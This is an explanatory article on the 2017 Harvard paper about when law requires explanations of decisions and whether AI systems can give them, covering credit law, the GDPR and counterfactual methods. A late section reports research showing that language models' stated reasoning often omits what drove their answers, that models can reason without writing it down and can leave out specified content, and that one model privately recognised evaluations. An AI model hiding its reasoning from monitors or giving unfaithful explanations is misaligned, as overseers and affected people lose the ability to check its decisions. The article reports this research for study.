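# "Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation", the 2017 Harvard paper

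## What is the paper, and when does it say the law demands an explanation?

*Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation* is a working paper that Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues at Harvard University released in November 2017. AI systems were then moving into medicine, policing and lending, and many people regarded them as black boxes whose route from input to decision nobody could follow. The group asked when American law requires human decision-makers to give reasons, and whether AI systems could give the same kind of reasons. They found that the law demands explanations in widely varying circumstances but requires fairly similar content, namely whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. They argued that AI systems can generally provide this information without anyone examining their inner workings, so for now the standard for AI should be similar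 to the one for people.

Doshi-Velez is a computer scientist at Harvard's engineering school, where her group is called the Data to Actionable Knowledge lab. Kortz worked at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic. They were lead authors for a ten-member working group at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society. The group, which included lawyers, computer scientists and a psychologist, Sam Gershman, met more than a dozen times. Its work was part of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint programme of Harvard and MIT. In *Designing Artificial Intelligence to Explain Itself*, the Berkman Klein Center's accompanying announcement, Kortz called the paper a starting point for a series of discussions and hoped for constructive feedback.

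The preprint server arXiv holds three versions, dated 3 November 2017, 21 November 2017 and 20 December 2019. The third, a rewritten "Working Draft", adds Kate Scott and Adrian Weller as authors. Its arXiv abstract mentions a review of the law and a list of technical considerations, but omits the verdict on feasibility and the recommendation found in the abstract of 21 November 2017. This is weak evidence that the group changed its mind, since arXiv limits the length of abstracts. The group's wording did vary on one point of substance. In the abstract on the Center's publication page, the group wrote that explanation should "often" be technically feasible, and in the text of 21 November that it should "generally" be.

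### What counts as an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as a description, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker took a particular set of inputs and reached a particular conclusion. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which any clarifying information can count, including general accounts of how gravity works or how to bake a cake.

The authors distinguish explanation from transparency, which means disclosing how a system works in general. A bank that published the full code of its scoring model would be transparent, but a customer it had turned down would still not know why. The bank could instead tell her that it rejected her application because of missed payments, without showing her any code. The authors point out that nobody asks human decision-makers to report the signals passing through their neurons, and a legal explanation doesn't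 need to trace the flow of bits through a machine either. Their technical case depends on this distinction because it lets them ask only for an account of a single decision, and that account must stay true when the inputs change slightly.

The definition fixes the form of an explanation. For its content the group proposed that an observer should be able to tell how far a given input determined or influenced the output, which means answering at least one of these questions:

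- What were the main factors in the decision? A court may want to confirm that a custody ruling took the child's interests into account, or that a prosecution did not take race into account. Ideally the list runs in order of weight.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This helps when the decision-maker holds a piece of information that has both proper and improper uses.
- Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different-looking cases alike? A bank may properly treat income as decisive, but customers could not trust or predict a bank that gave income different weight in apparently similar cases.

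The "at least one" standard is easy to meet. A bare list of factors is enough, even if the person who receives it cannot tell what would have changed the result.

The paper uses race in college admissions as its example for the second question. That example is now partly out of date, because in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court left colleges free to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. An admissions office can therefore still hold information that it may use for one purpose but not another, and asking whether the decision would have changed without that information is still a sensible way to check whether it was misused.

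### Three conditions for demanding one

Explanations take time and effort. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, which is why hospitals ask this of new doctors and not of experienced ones. Explanations can also mislead, because people are notoriously poor at reconstructing their own reasons. And having to explain a decision can change it, for better or worse. So the group looked for the circumstances in which society thinks the benefits of an explanation outweigh the drawbacks, and found three conditions.

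The decision must affect someone other than the person who made it. For example, an investor who loses a client's money may well have to explain their strategy to the client, but they don't have to explain it to anyone if they lose only their own money.

There must also be value in knowing whether the decision was a mistake. Usually the value lies in assigning blame and compensating the injured party, though an explanation can also improve future decisions. The authors' counterexample is a gambler who wins a round of roulette: the casino has no recourse, the situation will not repeat itself, and so there is no point in asking why the gambler chose that number. (The example assumes honest play. A casino that suspected cheating would have both a remedy and a good reason to ask.)

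Finally, there must be some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur. The inputs may be suspicious. For example, a surgeon might refuse to operate because of the phase of the moon, a lender might refuse a loan without checking the credit report, or a decision-maker might have access to a forbidden fact such as race or to a proxy for it (a permitted input that carries the same information). The outcome may also be suspicious, as when two apparently identical people get different answers or a self-driving car veers off an empty road. Even when the inputs and outcome look fine, the setting may give reason for concern. Corporate directors can enrich themselves at their shareholders' expense, so society may want them to explain their decisions publicly and in advance.

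Each of these conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and none alone determines whether the law demands an explanation. Less suspicion is needed when the injury is grave and the remedy is obvious, and strong suspicion can justify demanding an explanation for a minor harm.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues then matched the conditions to requirements in American lawsuits. The first two correspond to standing, the constitutional rule that a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can redress. The third corresponds to the burden of production, which requires the complaining party to present some evidence of wrongdoing before the other side has to answer. In many civil cases, once the plaintiff presents evidence of a bad decision, the defendant must give an innocent explanation or concede the error.

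The match is close for lawsuits. But standing and burdens of production apply only once someone has gone to court, and many duties to give reasons arise long before that.

### Five examples from American law

Below that general level the group found wide variation, and they gave five examples of it.

Strict liability is liability for causing an injury, whether or not the defendant did anything wrong. The defendant's reasons are irrelevant, so the law does not require an explanation even when the harm is severe. The aim is to make manufacturers responsible for testing their products, because they have the expertise. The paper's example is a person hurt by a poor product design, who could recover damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer arrived at the design. That example was already doubtful in 2017. As Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes, the American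 Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability, guidance that judges often treat almost as statute, moved design defects to a risk-utility test that is closer to negligence. A manufacturing flaw, where a single unit is made incorrectly, would have been a better example.

The law can stop demanding an explanation, as it did with divorce. Before 1969, an American couple could divorce only by showing that one spouse had committed a wrong such as adultery, abuse or desertion. California dropped the requirement that year, and every state now allows no-fault divorce. The authors attribute the change to new norms about privacy and autonomy, especially for women. Few decisions affect another person more than leaving a marriage, yet the law no longer requires a reason for it, which shows how weak the first condition can be.

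In discrimination cases, the amount of suspicion needed to trigger the duty to explain varies. Usually a plaintiff must offer some evidence of intentional bias before the defendant has to explain anything. In jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to shift the burden. The authors attribute this lower threshold to how severe and common such discrimination is, and to a moral judgement about it. Politics also affects the threshold. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement based on disproportionate effects, although the main employment statute still lets private plaintiffs rely on them.

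Administrative agencies must explain more when they adopt a policy than when they apply it. An agency that adopts a new policy must explain the change publicly. When it later applies the policy to a particular case, a court will usually presume that the decision is correct, and the agency need only show that it was not arbitrary or random. Some national security decisions may be exempt even from that requirement. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but courts still largely defer to an agency's judgement in a particular case, which is the deference that Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe.

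The contrast between judges and juries shows most clearly that high stakes alone do not create a duty to explain. A judge can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation, but must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge any error. Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness, even when the verdict has serious consequences. One justification is that jurors who had to explain their verdicts might favour popular but legally incorrect outcomes. Another is that challenges to their reasoning would slow the courts down and weaken confidence in trials.

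The authors concluded that whether a person must explain a decision depends on the kind of decision, the decision-maker's exposure to outside pressure, social norms, costs and benefits, and "a degree of historical accident".

Two of the examples don't fit the third condition well, though. The sentencing judge explains every sentence, including those nobody has questioned, and the agency explains every new policy. In both settings the explanation comes before any suspicion and allows people to form one.

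### The missing example: credit refusals

The 2017 paper uses loans as examples throughout, including a lender who skipped the credit report, a bank that weighs income inconsistently, and an applicant who wonders whether her gender counted against her. Yet it never mentions the American law on explaining loan decisions, which is the clearest case of a duty to explain even when no one has alleged an error.

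Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to cover discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, age and other grounds, along with a duty to give reasons. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application. Any applicant the lender turns down is entitled to a statement of specific reasons, without having to allege anything. The lender can either send the reasons automatically or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The same duty applies when a lender revokes credit or, in most cases, worsens the terms of an existing arrangement.

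Regulation B, which implements the Act, clarifies what "specific" means. A lender may not simply tell an applicant that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored and must include all the principal ones. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

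The bureau describes how to extract reasons from a scoring formula. One acceptable method is to average each factor's score among applicants who passed at or just above the minimum, then report the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below that average. Suppose an applicant got 10 points for length of residence and 30 for income, while those who narrowly passed averaged 25 and 35. The shortfalls are 15 and 5, so the notice lists length of residence first.

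This is an explanation in the group's sense, but a thin one, because it answers only the question about main factors. The lender need not state how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" where "too short a period of residence" would be more useful. The applicant also doesn't learn whether another year at the same address would have changed the result. Knight (2024), in a student note on AI and credit, writes that the notices are supposed to let people contest unfair decisions, dispute incorrect information and improve their creditworthiness. To improve their creditworthiness, applicants need an answer to the second question, about what would have changed the decision.

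The regulation also requires lenders to disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even when the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can sensibly describe, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can read but can't make sense of. A notice that cites the age of a car helps with inscrutability but doesn't explain why the car's age matters.

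One could stretch the third condition to cover credit by saying that Congress placed every lender under suspicion in advance, since it saw a need to keep sex and marital status out of lending when it wrote the original Act. The paper leaves some room for this, because its corporate directors must explain themselves even when inputs and outputs look proper. But the condition would then no longer separate the refusals that call for an explanation from those that do not. It also fails to account for the borrower whom the lender refused correctly, who is still entitled to reasons and can use them to do better next time. The simpler reading is that a legislature sometimes requires explanations for a whole class of decisions because the people affected cannot spot an error until they have seen the reasons. The other two conditions hold up well here, since a refusal affects somebody else and knowing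 the reason has obvious value.

The omission is odd, because Fortune's *Did Artificial Intelligence Deny You Credit?* (2017) had set out the problem of AI and refusal notices that March, eight months before the paper appeared. Lenders had also been drawing reasons out of scoring formulas for years, which would have been good evidence for the group's view that this sort of explanation is feasible, although simple scorecards are an easy case. O'Shaughnessy (2023), who takes the Act as one of several case studies, argues that the explanation techniques researchers have developed are often too complex, too uncertain or too restricted for the constraints under which policymakers and the law operate. Doshi-Velez's lab did turn to credit in August 2018, when the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative gave it $135,000 to build a prototype explanation tool for credit and bail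 decisions and to test in a randomised trial how such tools affect those decisions.

### Credit refusals in 2025 and 2026

The federal regulator, the CFPB, has been inconsistent about what the duty means for AI. In 2022 it issued a circular on lenders that use complex algorithms. Krieg DeVault, a law firm, summarises the circular as meaning that a lender cannot excuse a failure to comply by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Rohit Chopra, then the bureau's director, said in the announcement that the right to a specific explanation does not shrink because a company uses "a complex algorithm that it doesn't understand".

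On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew that circular and dozens of other documents through the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that, under the notice, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the bureau has since dropped a 2020 advisory on credit programmes for underserved communities as outdated, after rolling back its fair lending rule.

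The circular interpreted an Act of Congress that still entitles every refused applicant to specific reasons. A lender that cannot work out which factors its model scored faces the same legal problem as before, though the CFPB is less likely to investigate.

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve also cautioned that lenders who judge applicants by their rent and job histories may be using proxies that lead to unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Colorado has gone further with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks there will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct inaccuracies. The state's Department of Law has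 since adopted rules that add loan servicing and debt collection to its definition of financial services, PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports.

Here too the duty begins with the refusal, even if the customer suspects nothing. But a list of all the data is not yet an explanation in the sense of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, because a customer can find a wrong address or someone else's debt in it and still not know which of two hundred entries led to the loan being refused.

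## Can an AI system give the explanation the law asks for?

A list of all the data behind a refusal is useful only if somebody can work out which entries mattered. This takes only arithmetic for a simple scorecard, but looks much harder for a system with thousands of inputs and no readable formula. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued that an outsider could usually still do it by changing the inputs and observing how the output changed.

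### Explaining a decision from the outside

A court that asks why a bank refused a loan wants to know how certain factors affected that refusal. Computer scientists call this kind of answer a local explanation, because it covers a single decision rather than the system's overall behaviour. An investigator can get one by changing one entry in the applicant's file, running the system again and seeing whether the result changes. This method suits AI systems because anyone with access can run them thousands of times on slightly different inputs, which isn't possible with a loan officer. The tests might show that one applicant's result was most sensitive to previous payments and another's to income.

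The explanation also has to be causal. Suppose a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because of her low income, and the income figure turns out to be a bookkeeping error. She would then expect to get the loan. "Accountability of AI Under the Law" calls this property counterfactual faithfulness, meaning that when the inputs change slightly, the decision changes in the way the explanation implies. The requirement covers only similar cases. An explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient needn't hold for a young cancer patient, but it should hold for another elderly patient who is a little less frail.

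"Accountability of AI Under the Law" proposes generating explanations with an explanation system, a tool separate from the AI system itself. The AI system takes an input x and produces a prediction ŷ. The explanation system produces a rule, eₓ, that a person can understand. The rule takes the same input and produces its own prediction, ỹ. It is faithful if ỹ matches ŷ at x and still matches when x changes slightly, even if it is completely wrong about very different inputs. Nobody has to see the AI system's code, so a company could keep its model secret while another company specialised in explaining it.

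Since an investigator can count how often ỹ and ŷ match, a regulator could require faithful explanations for only some proportion of decisions and let the system use more complicated logic in the rest. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would also allow a small proportion of decisions to go unexplained as "too complex", when too many inputs interact for a short explanation. Measuring the share of matches is safer than accepting a claim of complexity, because a company could make that claim about the decisions it doesn't want to explain. But any quota is hard to reconcile with credit law, which gives every refused applicant a right to reasons, even when the decision is difficult to explain.

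### A loan, worked through

Suppose a lender scores each applicant by taking their income in thousands of dollars, subtracting 10 for each missed payment, and subtracting 12 if they live in postcode B. It approves anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant in postcode B with an income of $50,000 and no missed payments scores 38, so the lender refuses her. The explanation system has no access to the formula and can only submit altered copies of her application.

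| Change to the application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | Refused |
| Different recorded race | 38 | Refused |
| Postcode A instead of B | 50 | Approved |
| Income of 52 instead of 50 | 40 | Approved |

The explanation system might produce the rule "approve if income is at least 52" from these results. The rule is right about this applicant, and it stays right if her income rises or falls. The lender could truthfully tell her that another $2,000 a year would have got her the loan.

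A neighbour across the road, in postcode A, earns 45 and has missed no payments. The rule predicts a refusal, but he scores 45 and the lender approves him, so the rule fails when the postcode changes.

How badly the rule fails depends on which cases the investigator tries. With incomes of 48, 50, 52 and 54 in each postcode and no missed payments, the rule matches the lender in all four cases in postcode B but only two of the four in postcode A, or six out of eight overall. An explanation company that tested only postcode B would report a perfect score. "Accountability of AI Under the Law" requires a match under small changes to x but doesn't define "small", so it's unclear whether moving across the road counts. A regulator would have to decide that before the share of matching cases meant anything. A longer rule, "with no missed payments, approve at 40 in postcode A and at 52 in postcode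 B", matches all eight cases and also shows the applicant that her address raised the income she needed by 12.

### Proxies, and why the authors want protected data collected

Changing the applicant's recorded race made no difference. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest this kind of test for gender, running the application twice and reversing the gender the second time. If the results differ, gender played a role. A difference is good evidence, but the absence of one proves much less, because AI systems easily reconstruct traits they weren't given. They point out that shopping patterns or healthcare records can reveal a person's age, gender and socio-economic status. Deleting a protected trait from the inputs therefore doesn't keep it from influencing the decision.

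The postcode could be a proxy of this kind. Suppose 100 people apply from each postcode, and 80 of those in B and 10 of those in A are black. Then 80 of the 90 black applicants lose 12 points, compared with 20 of the 110 others. Black applicants lose almost 11 points on average and other applicants lose about 2, although the formula doesn't include race.

That calculation requires knowing the applicants' race. "Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" therefore concludes that the law must let companies collect data on the traits it wants to protect, and that designers should build ways to test whether a system is recreating those traits. It recommends that the data be used only for this testing, because otherwise a loan officer could look up an applicant's race and combine it with the AI system's recommendation.

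In the United States, Regulation B has long barred lenders from asking most credit applicants about their race, with home loans as the main exception. Even with that data, the calculation wouldn't settle whether the lender did anything wrong. Postcode might predict repayment for reasons unrelated to race, and whether a lender may use it anyway is a legal question that probing the system can't answer.

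### Where the authors expected trouble

The invented loan is an easy case because its inputs are already things people talk about. A self-driving car works from streams of sensor readings, and a clinical system may take in tens of thousands of variables where a doctor would say "sepsis" or "hypertension". A court can't use an explanation that one particular pixel was too dark. Somebody has to train the system to translate raw inputs into terms people understand, which generally takes many examples that contain both the raw data and the matching concept. "Accountability of AI Under the Law" describes the difficulties as relatively few where a law lists the relevant factors in advance. Medical researchers, for example, already had several algorithms for determining from a patient's records whether the patient had diabetes.

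Even with the right term, an investigator can't always vary it on its own. Changing a gender field in a database is easy. But to show that a security system using images of faces doesn't discriminate by gender, an investigator needs a second face that is similar in every way except gender. Since 2017, image generators have made altered faces easy to produce, but somebody still has to decide what to hold constant. If the new face also looks younger, a different result may be due to age.

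Lawsuits are harder still, since the parties often decide which factors matter only after the event. A human witness can answer a new question on the spot. But if the question is whether an AI system relied on age, and nobody measured age, nobody can tell which of the system's inputs act as proxies for it. "Accountability of AI Under the Law" suggests that the parties could quickly train a substitute measure or agree on one, perhaps through a third party. If they can't, courts can treat this like other missing evidence, by drawing inferences against the side that should have had it or imposing liability for unreasonable record-keeping.

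An investigator can rerun a decision only if the operator stored its input data, so designers have to plan for that storage before anyone complains. "Accountability of AI Under the Law" also recommends guidelines to ensure that the explanation system is faithful to the AI system. For this purpose it does recommend some transparency, in the form of evidence about which queries the explanation system ran.

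One technical premise of "Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" was already doubtful in 2017. The paper says that designers train AI systems to have relatively simple decision boundaries, so that tiny changes to the input don't change the output much, and that this makes the key factors easy to find. Designers do aim for that, but researchers had known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could change an image classifier's answer. In those cases, the key factor is a pattern of pixels that has no name.

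### Explanations that disagree, mislead or give too much away

Researchers have since found that explanation tools often disagree about the same decision, which doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is faulty. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that the official commentary on credit notices accepts more than one method. A lender may compare the refused applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants.

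In the invented example these methods give different answers. Suppose half of those who only just pass earn 40 in postcode A and the other half earn 52 in postcode B. Their average income is 46 and their average postcode deduction is 6. Compared with those averages, the refused applicant is 4 points better on income and 6 points worse on postcode, so her notice cites her postcode. Now suppose applicants as a whole earn 60 on average and come equally from both postcodes. Compared with them, she is 10 points worse on income and 6 worse on postcode, so her notice lists income first. A lender that wanted to avoid drawing attention to postcodes would therefore prefer the second method.

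A dishonest lender can also design a model to fool explanation tools. These tools often test a system with artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble any real applicant, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Researchers have shown that a model can be biased against real people but give unbiased answers to these inputs, so that the tool reports an unbiased rule. A log of the queries, which is the evidence Doshi-Velez and colleagues had in mind, wouldn't reveal the deception, because the tool really did run them. Rerunning stored decisions about real applicants would be more likely to reveal it.

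Feature attribution methods are also limited. They divide a score among the inputs, so that three years in the same job might contribute 8 points, but the applicant can't learn from this whether a fourth year would help. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that raises the scores of people who have spent two to four years in their job and lowers the scores of those who have stayed for five or more. Mathematicians have proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, some widely used attribution methods can do no better than guessing at what happens when an input changes. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them to find out whether changing a factor would have changed the decision.

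Barocas and colleagues mainly criticize the use of explanations as advice. They rely on argument and examples and report no experiments, but the examples are hard to dismiss. Someone told to earn $5,000 more may change jobs and be refused again because his length of employment has reset. Whether $5,000 of income or an extra year in the job counts as the smaller change depends on how the lender scales them, and a competitor with different data might equate a year with $10,000. Lenders also retrain their models, so a borrower who follows the advice may return to find that the rules have changed. Most methods treat the outcome as yes or no, but lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most money.

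Much of this matters less to the 2017 argument, which is mainly about holding decision-makers to account. A judge who wants to know whether gender affected a refusal doesn't care how easily the applicant could change jobs. But Barocas and colleagues also warn that methods which look for the easiest change can conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race, which does matter to a judge. The invented lender can truthfully tell its applicant to earn $2,000 more without mentioning that her address lowered her score by 12 points.

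The claim that a company can explain its decisions and keep its model secret is also doubtful. Suppose three refused applicants compare letters, each stating the income that would have been enough. The figure is 40 for the applicant in postcode A with no missed payments, 50 for the one in postcode A with one missed payment, and 52 for the one in postcode B with no missed payments. If they guess that the lender adds up points, they can work out the entire formula.

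Reconstructing a real model with hundreds of inputs would take far more letters. Still, Barocas and colleagues warn that giving people many alternative explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, risks revealing enough to reconstruct the model. So the secrecy claim is sound for an occasional explanation in a lawsuit but gets weaker with each one a company gives. American credit notices avoid the problem largely by being vague, since they don't have to state how large a change the applicant needed. Barocas and colleagues want the law, at a minimum, to make companies disclose how they generate their explanations. That would be a small burden, and refused applicants would at least learn that the lender had a choice in how to explain the decision.

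### Asking a language model for its reasons

In 2017, people could not simply ask a loan-scoring system why it had refused someone. They can now ask a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, to explain its decision, and it will answer fluently in human-interpretable terms. But the answer may have little to do with what produced the decision.

Researchers can check this in the same way, by varying the input. They add a hint to the answer to a question, confirm that the hint changes the model's answer, and then check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. When Anthropic's researchers ran this kind of test in 2025, the models usually didn't mention the hint. Explanations that leave it out fail the standard of counterfactual faithfulness, even if they sound sensible.

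The models in that test write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could monitor this text for signs that a model intended to misbehave. It called the method promising but imperfect, and warned that the method might be fragile.

The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

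The institute used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing down its steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

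These tests were about catching misbehaving AI agents, and assessing a loan application is different from solving a mathematics problem. But a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out the steps could probably assess a loan application without writing down the factor that decided it. Its chain of thought would then be no better as evidence than a loan officer's recollection.

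One response is to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, which makes it more urgent to develop monitors that do this. His team at Anthropic used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work and now concentrates on research with nearer-term uses in safety. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These changes lend some support to the 2017 paper's decision not to make legal explanation depend on a complete account of how a system works internally, since no such account is available yet.

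Partial views of a system's internal activity can still help. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool detected cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as an evaluation, but its output did not mention this. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

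The tool also reveals traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. This is directly relevant to proxies because the tool could show that a lending model had inferred an applicant's gender from a file that never stated it, but it wouldn't show that the model used the information. The training also doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a court would want the kind of corroboration that the researchers sought.

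The method that Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed still works on language models and doesn't rely on the model's generated descriptions of itself. An investigator can change the postcode in an application and run it again. This takes more care than with a scorecard. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so one changed result proves little until the investigator has run both versions many times. Changing an applicant's gender may mean altering her name, her pronouns and the women's college on her CV, which is the same problem as with the matching face. The lender also has to keep the exact version of the model along with the application. If it rents the model from a company that retires that version before the case comes to court, the investigator won't be able to rerun the application on it.

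## How does the paper bear on Europe's right to explanation?

An investigator can rerun a decision only if someone has the power to make the lender cooperate. In the United States, that power usually comes from a lawsuit or from a statute covering one kind of decision, such as credit. When the Harvard paper appeared in November 2017, the European Union had recently adopted a data protection law with a much wider reach, and scholars were arguing over whether it gave everyone a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

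### The provisions

The law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by a machine that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the company needs the decision for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

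Articles 13 to 15 require a company to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, as well as the decision's significance and envisaged consequences. The company must volunteer this information when it collects data from the person (Article 13) or gets the data elsewhere (Article 14). Under Article 15, the person can ask for it, including after a decision.

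Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, also lists safeguards for automated decisions, and this list includes a right to "an explanation of the decision reached". It is the only passage that plainly grants an explanation of a particular decision, but it isn't binding. Courts use recitals to interpret EU legislation, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

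Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, then at Oxford, started the argument in 2016 with a workshop paper, *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They wrote that the GDPR would effectively create such a right, relying mainly on its phrase about "the logic involved". They thought an explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that a person could learn which features mattered most or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant.

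Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision, and argued that the GDPR guarantees only the first, which they called a right to be informed. Their best evidence was that the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation into the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital. They also argued that because a company must give the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before it makes a decision, that information can only describe the system in general. They added that Article 15 uses the same words, and that "envisaged" consequences are future ones.

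Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. They argued that it must at least let that person use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of account are as separate as Wachter and her co-authors supposed. In the invented loan example, the refused applicant could use the lender's rule and her own data to work out why she scored 38.

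Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé reached a similar result in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017) by reading the phrase "logic involved" together with the right to contest and Article 12, which requires companies to communicate intelligibly. They also counted a decision as "solely" automated if a human merely rubber-stamped it, since otherwise a company could escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve".

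In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale focused less on whether the right existed than on its limits. They described the law as restrictive and unclear about when any such right would arise, because much depends on whether a decision is fully automated and significant enough. Even then, they doubted that an explanation would be much of a remedy, and they put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to erasure and mandatory impact assessments.

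Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had a good case that the wording of the GDPR's articles creates no right to explanation. But European courts also consider a provision's context and purpose, and a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it.

### The Harvard paper's place in the dispute

Doshi-Velez and colleagues cited both Goodman and Flaxman and their Oxford critics, and listed Malgieri and Comandé among their references. They addressed the dispute over the GDPR's text in one clause, writing that the final version requires explanation only "in very limited contexts". They conceded slightly more than Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi did, because they assumed that the GDPR sometimes requires an explanation. They didn't interpret any of its articles to support this, and the rest of their legal analysis is about American law, so the paper is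 not an authority on what the GDPR means.

The paper contributes to the European debate by addressing what an explanation should contain. The Harvard group's distinction between transparency and explanation roughly matches the one that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi at Oxford drew between describing a system and explaining a decision. The Harvard group called explaining individual decisions feasible, while the Oxford group said the GDPR does not guarantee such explanations. Both could be right, since companies may be able to give explanations that no law requires.

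The American and European approaches also differ in what they require before someone can demand an explanation. The paper's third condition is some reason to suspect an error. A person who makes a request under Article 15 needs no such reason, much like an American whom a lender has refused credit.

### Counterfactual explanations

In the same month Wachter and Mittelstadt, now with the computer scientist Chris Russell, published *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They proposed telling people the smallest change that would have produced a different result. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered him one at £45,000.

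To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered application x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the system's score for the altered application and y′ is the score the person needed. The first term is large when f(x′) is far from y′. The second, d, measures how far the altered application is from the real one, x. The computer increases λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. To compare changes in different units, d divides each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by $20,000, the extra $2,000 that the invented applicant needed counts as only 0.1, so the search would probably raise the income before it changed the address.

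They tested the method on a model that predicted law students' grades from race, an entrance test and earlier marks. Some of the explanations changed the student's race as well as the test score, which showed that the model relied on race.

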